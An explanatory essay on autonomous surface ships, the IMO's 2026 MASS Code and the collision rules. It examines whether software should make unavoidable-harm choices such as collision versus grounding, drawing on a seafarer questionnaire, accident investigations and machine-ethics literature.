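# Autonomous ships and choices between harms: should AI decide when human life is at risk?

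## Autonomous ships and the rules for avoiding collision

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its functions without human intervention. The official term is maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. These ships share the water with conventional ones and must follow the same traffic rules. Collision avoidance is the function that most directly affects human life. It involves noticing another vessel, working out whether the two will collide, and changing course or speed in time.

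Suppose a cargo ship is heading due north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) at night, with software controlling its rudder and engine. Five nautical miles away, about 37 degrees to the right of the bow, a small coaster is heading due west at 9 knots. If neither ship changes course or speed, both will reach the same spot in 20 minutes. The collision rules require the cargo ship to keep clear, so the software has to turn right or slow down early enough for the people on the coaster to see that the ship is doing so. This is routine in open water but much harder with a shoal or a third boat to the right.

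### Degrees of autonomy and modes of operation

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, began in 2018 to examine how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). For that exercise, the IMO sorted the ships into four degrees of autonomy. At degree one, seafarers aboard operate the ship and some processes run automatically. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship while seafarers remain aboard. At degree three, people control the ship remotely with no seafarers aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes much the same range without numbering the degrees.

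In May 2026 the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which leaves the four degrees of autonomy out of its definitions. It defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". In place of the scale, it uses a description of each ship's modes of operation, covering which functions are autonomous, which are remotely operated, and whether anyone is aboard. The mode may change from one phase of a voyage to the next. No single degree on the old scale would describe a ship that steered itself across open water and passed to a remote operator at the harbour approach, with an engineer aboard tending the machinery throughout.

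The change helps answer the question of what AI may decide, because it treats autonomy as a property of a function instead of a whole ship. Under the Code, a process is autonomous if, in specified conditions, it determines control actions without human intervention, and "control action" covers gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. One can therefore ask separately whether software may watch the radar, choose a manoeuvre or carry it out. A ship counts as a MASS only if its technology is remote or autonomous and augments or replaces work that a crew aboard would otherwise do, so more automation alone is not enough.

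In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal commentary on an advanced draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between this definition and the requirement for human oversight and control. She doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under that requirement. The contradiction seems smaller than she suggests, because a function can determine its own actions in specified conditions while someone stands ready to interrupt it. But she is right that the Code leaves little room for a ship nobody is watching, and in the adopted text the IMO acknowledges that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations.

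### Master, remote operator and remote operations centre

The master has overall legal responsibility for a ship and, on a conventional ship, lives aboard. Under the MASS Code, the master may instead work from a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. If anyone is aboard, though, the master should be too. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and that master should have the means to intervene.

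A remote operator is a qualified person who runs some or all of a ship's functions from such a centre. The IMO wants remote operators to hold qualifications no lower than those in its 1978 convention on seafarers' training, and it lets them keep the navigational watch from ashore. Each centre needs a separate certificate for every autonomous ship it operates. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review of its approval, since an operator who can follow the traffic around one ship may not be able to follow it around two. Ramidi's *The MASS Code* points out that it is still unclear how many ships one person can supervise.

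Even if the northbound cargo ship has no one aboard, it has a master, who may be at a desk far away and may not be looking at the right screen when the coaster appears.

### What the MASS Code covers and when it will bind

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. It took effect on 1 July and is non-mandatory for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code is meant to provide the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship, and the voluntary period lets governments test it before it becomes binding.

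The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. An eligible cargo ship comes under the Code only if its flag state judges that complying with the existing instruments is impracticable or insufficient.

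The IMO plans to develop the mandatory version of the code in 2028, drawing on what it calls an experience-building phase, to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The first step is the safety committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalize the framework for the experience-building phase there, whereas the IMO mentions only re-establishing a working group to develop it. Since the committee has not yet met, it is safer to rely on the IMO's more modest expectation.

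Delegations broadly supported adoption in May but raised reservations that the phase will have to address. According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. Other delegations insisted on clear human roles and effective oversight in every mode of operation, or warned that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to supervise such ships.

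### Ships in service in late 2026

According to the IMO, only a limited number of ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, but a growing number are in successful trials. Kei, a vice president of ABS, a classification society that sets and checks technical standards for ships, reports in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

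The all-electric Norwegian ship *Marit* was built to cross the Oslofjord uncrewed, but it carries two people while it waits for final approval, according to Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. The same article describes *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that sails with nobody aboard, and shore crews who each oversee several vessels. Singapore's port authority agreed in August 2026 to trial autonomous and remote operations with the marine technology company Ocean Infinity. According to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations*, a Singapore minister called the company's Armada fleet the first in the industry to hold a statement of compliance for remote operations from the classification society DNV.

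On large ocean-going ships, the software mostly advises the crew. Recent AI navigation projects have generally aimed only to assist the bridge team, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, although the shipping company Polaris is now evaluating a bridge with nobody on it for the open ocean. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* describes a large cargo ship crossing an ocean without a crew as still a longer-term prospect. It also cites a consultancy's count of 825 designs and prototypes for autonomous craft, including underwater vehicles and gliders, from more than 300 suppliers.

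Most crewless vessels now in use are small ones that survey the seabed, inspect cables and pipelines or monitor wind farms. They usually stay in national waters under domestic rules. A 24-metre vessel is also almost certainly below 500 gross tonnage, so the MASS Code was not written for most of today's crewless vessels.

### The collision rules

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs) are the traffic rules that bind ships worldwide. The IMO requires autonomous ships to follow them and gives those ships no privilege over conventional ones, so the coaster's crew don't need to know whether a person or a program is steering the ship to their south.

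The first duty is to keep a proper lookout. Rule 5 requires every vessel to do so at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means, so that it can fully appraise the situation. A ship with no one aboard must rely on cameras, microphones, radar and perhaps a remote operator to keep that lookout.

Under Rule 7 a vessel must then use all available means to judge whether a risk of collision exists, and must assume that it does if there is any doubt. The traditional test is the compass bearing. If another vessel draws nearer and its bearing does not appreciably change, the two are on course to collide. The coaster stays 37 degrees off the cargo ship's bow for the full 20 minutes as it approaches, so the test shows a risk of collision. Rule 7 also warns against assumptions from scanty information, especially scanty radar information, which matters a good deal for software that relies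 on sensors to detect other vessels.

Navigators and programs put a number on the risk with the closest point of approach, the smallest distance two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed. Its companion measure is the time left until then. Let **r** be the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. Then

time to closest approach: t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

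closest point of approach: |**r** + t**v**|

The coaster starts 3 miles east and 4 miles north of the cargo ship, so **r** = (3, 4). It moves west at 9 knots while the cargo ship moves north at 12, so **v** = (−9, −12). Since **r** · **v** is −75 and |**v**|² is 225, t is one third of an hour, at which point the distance between the ships is zero.

Rule 8 governs action to avoid a collision. Such action must be positive, taken in ample time and in keeping with good seamanship, the standard of care expected of competent seafarers, which the COLREGs invoke where no exact rule fits. A change of course or speed should also be large enough for the other vessel to notice readily, and it should result in the vessels passing at a safe distance. For example, if the cargo ship turns 30 degrees to the right at once, the closest point of approach increases from zero to about 1.6 miles. A turn of 5 degrees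 increases it to less than 0.3 miles, and the coaster's watch might not notice the turn. If the ship waits 15 minutes, until the vessels are 1.25 miles apart, and then turns 30 degrees, they pass about 0.4 miles apart. These figures leave out the time a heavy ship needs to swing onto its new heading, so the late turn would leave even less room.

Which of the two must act depends on how they meet. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other is the stand-on vessel. If the software were on the coaster instead, it would have the stand-on vessel's duties. Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed at first, since the give-way vessel is planning around them. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre. When the two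 are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help to avoid one. If it acts at the earlier, optional stage, it should, where circumstances allow, avoid turning left for a vessel on its left, because the coaster could otherwise turn towards a cargo ship that has belatedly begun its right turn.

Under Rule 2, which qualifies all the others, following the rules does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances of the case. It also requires mariners to consider all dangers of navigation and collision, and any special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. This narrow permission matters because the rules do not always settle what a vessel should do. For example, Rule 9, on narrow channels, can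 conflict with Rule 18, on which kinds of vessel keep clear of which.

Rules 2, 5, 7, 8 and 17 give no distances or times. An officer on the bridge judges what "ample time" and "safe distance" mean from training and the conditions at sea. For software, someone has to set the numbers beforehand or specify a method for calculating them. The MASS Code provides neither. It calls for timely action based on a risk assessment, and the action should not create another situation with intolerable risk to the autonomous ship, other ships or the marine environment, but the IMO does not rank these three.

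## When every option harms someone: collision, grounding and what seafarers would do

In an unavoidable-harm choice, every action available to the person or program steering a ship can be expected to injure someone or cause serious damage. Few decisions at sea are like this. When the northbound cargo ship and the coaster meet five miles apart, a 30-degree turn to the right is an ordinary avoidance manoeuvre because it harms nobody.

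Now suppose there is fog, and the cargo ship's radar shows a faint echo that could be the coaster or a buoy. There is probably still an action that would harm no one, but the software can't identify it. This is a hard judgement under uncertainty, though slowing down or getting a better look may make the decision routine again. If the ship does nothing until the coaster is 200 metres away, they will meet in about 26 seconds, which is too soon for a heavy ship to turn very far. By then the software can probably change only the angle and speed of the impact.

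The options available to a crew depend on the time left, and many choices between harms arise because somebody put off an ordinary manoeuvre. A crew can judge its options only by what it knows, so it may believe that every option will cause harm when one would not. A situation counts as unavoidable harm only if harm is likely whatever the crew does, since any turn has some small chance of going wrong.

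Some of these choices are between the people on one vessel and the people on another, or between a ship's own crew and strangers. Others are between people and a ship, its cargo or the marine environment.

### Choosing which vessel to hit

*Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* (L. He, 2024) describes two cases. In the first, an autonomous ship can no longer avoid hitting one of two other vessels and has to choose which. The paper gives no speeds, distances or numbers of people. Such a situation is probably rare, because it requires two vessels close ahead, no room to pass between or around them, and no time to stop.

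Even then, the software would have to decide how much to slow down as well as which vessel to hit. Rule 8 requires a vessel to slow down, stop or reverse its engines if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time. Slowing down also helps when a collision is certain, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A ship that slows from 12 knots to 8 loses more than half of that energy, whichever vessel it hits.

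The COLREGs don't specify which vessel that should be. Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep clear of a sailing vessel, and both to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, but this order is mostly based on how easily each kind of vessel can manoeuvre and isn't a ranking of the people aboard. The software would also have very little information about those people. Larger vessels broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, but a small wooden boat may broadcast nothing, and a radar echo doesn't show whether the boat has two people aboard or twelve.

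### A small boat in a narrow channel

In the second case, which is easier to imagine, a large ship is following a narrow coastal channel and a small boat is in the way. The boat's crew may not follow the COLREGs, may not recognise what they should do, or may have no means of communicating. He adds that such boats are often wooden, which gives them a weak radar echo, and that they tend to turn, speed up or stop abruptly. The paper presents the choice as either keeping course and speed or steering out of the way. In practice, the ship can continue in the hope that the boat moves, slow down, or leave the channel and perhaps run aground.

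Holding course may kill the people in the boat, and a loaded tanker that runs aground may spill its cargo. Slowing down makes the ship harder to steer. A rudder turns a ship by deflecting the water that flows past it, and its force varies roughly with the square of the water's speed, so halving that speed leaves about a quarter of the force. Stopping the propeller weakens the rudder further, because the propeller normally drives a stream of water over it. The wind and current push on the ship as hard as before, so a ship that slows too much may swing across the channel and hit the bank or the boat.

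A current running across a channel can make a ship take up much more of the channel's width, because the ship has to point into the current to follow a straight line. With a 1.5-knot current straight across its path, a tanker 183 metres long and 32 metres wide has to point about 8 degrees into the current when moving at 10.8 knots through the water, and its hull takes up a strip about 57 metres wide. At 5 knots, it has to point about 17 degrees into the current, and the strip widens to about 86 metres.

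The COLREGs account for this limit. Under Rule 19, as printed in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), a vessel in fog that can't avoid a close encounter with another vessel ahead must slow to the minimum speed "at which she can be kept on her course" and, if necessary, stop altogether. But the need to keep steering doesn't justify a fast passage. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed speed in a narrow channel among the safety issues in a collision on the Houston Ship Channel that spilled more than 11,000 barrels of petrochemicals.

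### How Rule 9 and Rule 18 pull apart

If the small boat is fishing, two rules seem to contradict each other. Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, but Rule 9 forbids a vessel engaged in fishing from impeding any other vessel navigating within a narrow channel. The ship's officer and the fishing crew could each cite a rule and expect the other vessel to move.

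Under Rule 8, the ship does not have priority in the channel, although Rule 18 might suggest that it does because it begins by making an exception for whatever Rule 9 requires. A vessel that must not impede another has to act early to leave enough room, and it keeps this obligation if a risk of collision develops. But once there is such a risk, the other vessel is also "fully obliged" to follow the steering rules. He likewise concludes that Rule 9 does not change the ship's duty to give way.

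The fishing crew should make room while the ship is still far off. If they don't, the ship must keep clear of them with less room to do so. Rule 2 might then excuse a departure from the rules, but it doesn't specify whether a grounding or a collision is worse.

The usual passing distances don't help either. He cites a guideline of one nautical mile in restricted waters and notes that mariners usually regard a channel two miles wide as narrow. A ship passing one mile from a boat in the middle of such a channel would be on the bank.

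The software also has to work out whether the boat is fishing. Rule 3 counts a vessel as engaged in fishing only if its gear restricts its ability to manoeuvre, as nets and trawls do. Trolling lines don't count. According to He, it is often impossible to tell whether a boat is fishing. If it isn't, Rule 18 gives it no special protection, but another rule may still require the ship to keep clear. In fog, Rule 18 doesn't apply until one vessel can see the other.

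### What the seafarers answered

He used a questionnaire to put the problem to seafarers and others in the industry. The paper lists 31 people: ten masters, five chief mates (the masters' deputies), ten second or third mates, two pilots, two maritime lawyers and two officials of a maritime safety authority. It groups 17 of them under oil and chemical tankers and 14 under bulk carriers and container ships. Four of the five chief mates never replied, so there were at most 27 answers.

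| Respondents | Number listed | Answer reported by He |
|---|---|---|
| Masters, oil and chemical tankers | 5 | In extreme circumstances, the master of a very large crude carrier will ram any vessel in the way |
| Master and maritime superintendent, tankers | 1 | Call traffic control, pass as close as possible, use the anchor before grounding; if forced to choose, avoid the other vessel and put human life first |
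| Masters, bulk and container ships | 2 | Don't run aground; keep speed to a minimum to reduce the damage from a collision |
| Master and university professor, bulk and container ships | 1 | Run aground, with human life as the priority |
| Master and maritime lawyer, bulk and container ships | 1 | Hard to answer; a test of human nature rather than of ship handling |
| Chief mates | 5 | One reply: better to run aground than to injure people |
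| Second and third mates | 10 | Almost unanimous: follow the COLREGs and run aground rather than collide |
| Pilots | 2 | Slow to the minimum speed that allows steering, anchor if necessary, and ask for tugs and pilot boats to drive the other vessel away |
| Maritime lawyer, tankers | 1 | Follow the COLREGs and slow down, though not drastically; a collision would not count as intentional or reckless, which matters for exemption from liability |
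| Maritime lawyer, bulk and container ships | 1 | Confident of getting through; the ship handler needs both care and courage |
| Maritime safety officials | 2 | Call the master and keep avoiding a collision until the master takes over; sinking the other vessel or causing casualties could be worse than grounding |

The tanker masters gave the most startling answer. The explanation, attributed to "the master" in the singular, was that a fully loaded crude carrier may hold 300,000 tons of oil, draw more than 21 metres and respond very poorly to its controls, and that it may spill oil if it runs aground. The answer is worded as a statement about what such a master will do, so it isn't clear whether all five were defending the practice or one of them was describing it.

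He then summarises the answers by profession, sometimes claiming more than they support. He concludes that masters of large ships with dangerous cargo prefer a collision to grounding, without mentioning the tanker master who put human life first. He says that cargo and container ship masters share a policy of slowing down to limit the damage, although one of them would run aground and another wouldn't commit to a choice. He also concludes, from one person's answer, that chief mates usually choose to save life by grounding.

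Even with a larger sample, the answers would be hard to compare. The respondents answered freely, and He reports no fixed scenario with a speed, a depth or a number of people in the boat, so each could picture a different ship. A master thinking of a crude carrier and a third mate thinking of a container ship may have disagreed more because of the ship than because they valued life differently. Assuming that none of the mates had held command, they had also never had to answer for the decision as masters do.

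Several respondents tried to avoid the choice. The pilots wanted tugs to clear the channel, and the tanker master who put life first wanted to squeeze past the boat. Squeezing past can also fail. NTSB's *Speed a Factor in 2023 Collision Between Tugboat, Tanker* (2024) describes how the water flowing around a moving tanker drew in a tug manoeuvring nearby in the Corpus Christi Ship Channel in Texas. The tanker's propeller broke open the tug's hull. A fishing boat at the same distance might have even less engine power to pull away.

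None of the reported answers says which of two vessels to hit. The questionnaire therefore tells us nothing about He's first case.

### Two accidents

Investigated accidents give some idea of how such decisions arise. On 14 January 2020, the chemical tanker *Bow Fortune* was entering Galveston, Texas, in dense fog while the trawler *Pappy's Pride* was heading out to catch shrimp. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Tanker Bow Fortune and Commercial Fishing Vessel Pappy's Pride* (2021), the channel was about 244 metres wide and visibility was about 0.2 miles. The tanker's pilot had the engine at full ahead, a common practice at that entrance, to counter a cross current he estimated at 1.5 knots.

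The trawler turned towards the channel, and nobody on it answered the pilot's radio calls. About two minutes before the collision, the pilot ordered a right turn to take the tanker out of the channel and away from the trawler. Fourteen seconds later he reduced the engine to half ahead, then to slow ahead. The tanker was still moving at 11 knots when it struck the trawler just outside the channel. Three of the four people on the trawler died.

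The pilot left the marked channel to avoid the smaller vessel, which is close to what the junior mates said they would do. The NTSB report doesn't state whether he expected to run aground, and it mentions no grounding. Electronic data showed the trawler turning about 15 degrees to the left just before the impact. According to the report, the two vessels might have scraped past each other or missed altogether if the trawler had held its earlier heading. The pilot was guessing what the trawler's captain would do, so for most of those two minutes he faced a hard judgement under uncertainty.

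In the other accident, the apparent choice was based on a mistake. On 8 November 2018 the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad*, with 137 people aboard, was heading south through a fjord at about 17 knots. The loaded oil tanker *Sola TS* had just left its terminal and was coming the other way. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) found that the tanker's deck lights made its navigation lights hard to see, and that the frigate's officer of the watch mistook the tanker for a stationary object near the shore.

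Sixty-seven seconds before the collision, the pilot on the tanker told the frigate by radio to turn right immediately. The officer refused, believing a right turn would bring the frigate too close to the lighted object. By the time the officer realised the object was moving, the ships were about 250 metres apart. On the tanker, the master had ordered the engines stopped, and the pilot ordered full astern 25 seconds before the impact. Seven of the frigate's crew suffered minor injuries.

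The frigate then ran aground. According to NSIA (2021), the same investigators under a new name, the bridge crew believed they could no longer control the steering or propulsion from the bridge, and the navigators thought they had already tried everything to stop the ship. The situation was more complicated than anything they had trained for.

Both crews ran out of time while they were still working out what the other vessel was or what it would do, and neither calmly compared a collision with a grounding and chose one. Software could make the same mistakes. If it mistook a moving tanker for part of the shore, it might apply a sensible rule about collision and grounding to a situation that didn't exist.

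### Decisions in the agony of the moment

Under the doctrine of the agony of the moment, courts are slow to blame a mariner for a wrong last-minute decision if another vessel's fault created the emergency. In *The Bywell Castle* (1879), the English Court of Appeal cleared a steamer whose crew had made a wrong turn just before a collision, because the other vessel had put the steamer in extreme danger. The doctrine is much less help to a mariner whose own earlier negligence caused the emergency. The Maritime Executive's *Roboethics and the Collision Regulations* uses "agony of collision" for the extreme form of a forced error, when a mariner may have no way to avoid every danger.

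The tanker lawyer's answer in the questionnaire was about whether a collision would count as intentional or reckless, in which case the shipowner could lose an exemption from liability. The agony of the moment concerns a different question, whether the mariner was at fault at all.

The doctrine suits software badly. It excuses people partly because they are frightened and have only seconds to think. A program runs the same calculation at 200 metres as at five miles, and its designers had months to consider what it should do. But a program may have information as poor as the *Bow Fortune*'s pilot had about the trawler, and it seems fair to make some allowance for that.

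### What the disagreement means for software

The questionnaire answers are too few and too vague to show that there is no right answer. Some of the disagreement is probably about facts, such as how likely the boat is to move or how badly a given seabed would damage a given ship, and better charts and models could settle part of it. The rest, which sensors can't settle, is about how large an oil spill would have to be to justify risking someone's life to prevent it.

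The disagreement doesn't show that people handle these situations better than a machine would, either. He asked people what they would do and had no way to check whether it would have worked. A program that always grounded the ship would do what almost all the junior mates recommended, but the tanker masters would think it wrong, if they meant their answer as advice.

A common instruction to designers is to build software that does what a competent seafarer would do, since the COLREGs fall back on good seamanship. That may be good enough in open water, but it is inadequate in He's narrow channel, where experienced masters gave opposite answers. Somebody has to choose which of them the software should copy, and may do so without realising it.

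The respondents agreed more on what to do before harm became unavoidable. The pilots, a tanker master, a lawyer and two cargo ship masters all mentioned slowing down, calling for help or using the anchor, and a designer can build on that without deciding whether a life outweighs an oil spill. The paper cites the pilots' long list of measures as a reason to have human pilots handle autonomous ships in coastal waters. It concludes more broadly that AI, which is meant to help and serve people, must not be given choices that could harm human life.

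## The argument that AI made to serve people must not be given such choices

The principle that AI must not be given choices that could harm human life appears only in part of one sentence near the end of He's paper. The paper asserts this principle more than it argues for it, and the only reason it gives is that AI's role is to help and serve people. The same sentence predicts that an autonomous ship able to learn by itself will face ethical choices. It comes just after a summary of the questionnaire, but the questionnaire asked seafarers what to do with a ship, not whether a machine may decide.

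To test the principle, one has to supply the steps that would lead to it. A fair reconstruction looks like this:

1. AI exists to help and serve people.
2. Nobody may put something that exists to serve people in a position to choose their harm.
3. An autonomous ship will meet choices that could harm human life.
4. So nobody may leave those choices to the AI that steers the ship.

The third premise, that any AI system working in the field will eventually have to decide between two undesirable outcomes, is the easiest to accept. He takes it from a general paper on AI. It is doubtful for one ship in one year, but close to certain for a large fleet over several decades. The more certain such choices are, though, the harder the conclusion is to put into practice. Either a person has to make them in time, or the ship has to stay out of the waters where they arise. He takes both approaches. He wants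 human pilots in coastal waters, and he advises the IMO to be cautious about applying the COLREGs directly to autonomous ships, arguing that the rules call for subjective value judgements and therefore suit vessels with humans in command.

### Whether a serving role excludes harmful choices

The first premise, that AI is made to serve people, could be a description or a norm. The description is false of some AI, such as the software in weapons. It is also incomplete for a cargo ship, whose software serves the owner and whoever is waiting for the cargo, but not the people in a small wooden boat ahead. The norm that AI ought to benefit people is easy to accept, but it doesn't bar AI from any particular decision. If a program hit fewer boats than tired officers do, the norm would favour letting the program steer.

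The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which looks wrong as stated. A surgeon who operates accepts some chance that the patient will die. An airline pilot with no working engines chooses where to come down. The master of a ship on fire may have to close off a compartment before everyone is out of it. All three serve people, and they face these choices because their patients and passengers need somebody to make them.

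The patient has agreed to the operation, whereas the crew of the wooden boat never agreed to anything. But they never agreed to the master's judgement either, so their lack of consent is not an objection to AI in particular. A better objection is that surgeons, pilots and masters are human, but it applies to any machine, whether or not it was made to serve people.

Devices that serve people can also harm them. Airbags protect most people in a crash but have killed a few, and a sensor controls whether they fire, without human approval. Most people accept this because engineers chose the threshold beforehand, knowing that some injuries would follow. The second premise may not be meant to cover such devices. If so, it needs narrower wording and a justification other than the fact that AI is made to serve people.

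### Asimov's First Law and its clause on inaction

The principle resembles the First Law of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 story *Runaround*. Under the law, a robot may not injure a human being or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. The first half seems to support He, but the second half is a problem because it forbids the robot to stand aside.

A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres every minute, even if its software doesn't choose between the boat and the bank. Not choosing would in effect be a choice to hold course, and under the First Law the software would be responsible for any harm that followed. When every available action is likely to hurt someone, the law forbids all of them and gives no guidance about which to take.

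Asimov saw that removing the clause on inaction makes things worse. In *Little Lost Robot* (1947), a research station has robots built without the clause because ordinary robots keep dragging scientists out of radiation that is harmless for short periods. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it.

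A moving ship is much like that weight. Setting a course towards a distant boat harms nobody as long as the ship can still turn. If the rule covers only what the software actively does, the software can set that course, then do nothing and let the ship hit the boat without breaking the rule. A principle for ships therefore has to cover inaction too, so the software can't obey it by doing nothing.

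### Courage, humanity and judgement

If AI's role of serving people doesn't justify denying it these choices, perhaps some defect in machines does. He suggests that extreme manoeuvres involve virtue, humanity, courage and value judgements, and asks how anyone could express bravery in a rule-based program. He predicts that autonomous ships without enough courage will probably have more accidents in restricted coastal waters, but gives no data. He also worries that a ship brave enough to pass close to fishing boats would risk collisions that could kill people.

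Both worries fit Aristotle's view that courage lies between cowardice and rashness. But courage in a person largely means handling fear, and a program has no fear. The safety of the people in the boat depends on how close the ship passes, how fast it is going and when it stops. Engineers can test all of these without settling whether the program is brave. Timidity is still an ordinary safety problem, because a ship that halts in a busy channel at every doubtful echo obstructs everyone behind it.

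The objection that machines lack moral judgement is harder to dismiss. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) treats it as plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities that people rely on in moral decisions, such as empathy. An earlier paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015), raises a similar worry about weapons. It contends that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. People notice that a fact matters morally, imagine how things look to others and revise their principles when a case goes against them. If a machine can do none of this, it can't replicate human moral judgement, however many rules it follows.

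They cite John Stuart Mill's remark that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. The drafters of the COLREGs evidently agreed, because Rule 2 permits departures from the other rules without listing when they are allowed. So a program that only follows a list of rules will eventually encounter a case where following the list is wrong.

One reply is that much current software learns from examples instead of following a list. This helps with ordinary variation, but it may make the program's behaviour in a very unusual case harder to predict. Another reply is that people also get such cases wrong. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that a robot could behave more morally than human combatants, and uses the average human soldier as the standard instead of moral perfection. It cites a U.S. Army medical survey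 from the Iraq War, which found large numbers of admitted and unreported war crimes.

At sea, comparing a machine with the average human officer works well for routine navigation, where one could count collisions per million miles. It works badly for choices between harms, because these are so rare that nobody has measured how well human officers handle them.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and his co-authors have a second objection, which applies even if a machine chooses as well as a wise person would. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that they saw two weaknesses in earlier objections to autonomous weapons. Most depended on faults that better technology could fix, such as poor targeting. Most would also have counted against driverless cars, which people generally welcome.

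Their own objection is that a machine cannot act for a reason, even when it decides well. Acting for a reason, they argue, requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action or finding that it weighs on one's mind, and a machine has no such attitudes. They compare the machine with a sociopathic soldier who obeys every law of war but cares nothing for the lives of his victims. Many people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war, even if their conduct were faultless. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, classes this as an argument in principle, because it is meant to hold even if the machine's decisions are as good as a human being's.

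Applied to ships, the objection is that software which runs a tanker aground to spare three people in a boat does the right thing, but not for their sake, because it does nothing for anyone's sake. It is hard to see what the three people could complain about. If they could choose between a caring captain with a 60 percent chance of missing them and an uncaring program with an 80 percent chance, they would presumably choose the program.

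Purves and colleagues describe their objection as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, for example if the machines made fewer mistakes. They also treat driverless cars more leniently than weapons, because the benefit of such a car comes from seeing more and reacting faster than a human driver, not from skill at moral decisions. Most of what a ship's software does is useful for the same reason. So their objection gives some reason against letting software choose between victims, but it doesn't establish He's claim that AI "must not" be given such choices.

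Real soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge. In a later reply, *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill? (2022)* argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is therefore morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Mariners can also act for the wrong reasons, though less violent ones. A master, unlike software, has a career to protect, and might hold course because a grounding would end it or because the ship is late. One lawyer in the questionnaire answered largely in terms of liability.

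But this reply goes too far, at least for ships. The people who build or buy the software can put their own motives into it. If they give too much weight to delay or hull damage, that bias will affect every voyage of every ship that uses the program, whereas a master with the same bias affects only one ship, and a mate standing nearby might object.

### Machines that reason from obligations

Some researchers are trying to build machines that at least process moral reasons explicitly. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), presents a prototype based on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Designers usually add ethics by attaching a number to each outcome. Dargasz objects that this implicitly commits them to judging actions by their consequences alone.

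The thesis uses a simulated robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about on the bridge, and some fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. The program works in four steps:

1. It recognises morally relevant facts, such as that a person is in the water.
2. A default rule, meaning a rule that holds unless something overrides it, links each fact to an obligation. A person in the water creates an obligation to rescue, and a person on the bridge creates an obligation not to push.
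3. If the robot can't meet both obligations, a priority order determines which one prevails.
4. Separate modules make the robot's behaviour comply. One can block forbidden moves, and another can train the robot to carry out a rescue.

The robot learns the right rules through correction. After a bad decision, a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it which reason it overlooked, and the program adds the missing rule or changes the order of its rules. In the experiments, another program acted as the judge. Dargasz reports promising first results in these simulated worlds, and limitations in both the design and the prototype.

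One could write similar rules for a ship. A boat ahead would create an obligation to keep clear, and a shoal beside a loaded tanker an obligation not to run aground. Unlike with a single score, an investigator could see afterwards which obligation took priority. But someone has to set the order of priority, and a ship trained on the judgments of five tanker masters might do the opposite of one trained on the judgments of ten junior mates.

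The thesis acknowledges as a weakness that its framework neglects consequences and their likelihood, and suggests that future work might use expected outcomes to help rank the reasons. This matters a great deal at sea. The *Bow Fortune*'s pilot, meeting a trawler in fog, had to guess which way it would turn, and a rule that a pilot must keep clear of a boat ahead is not much help with that guess.

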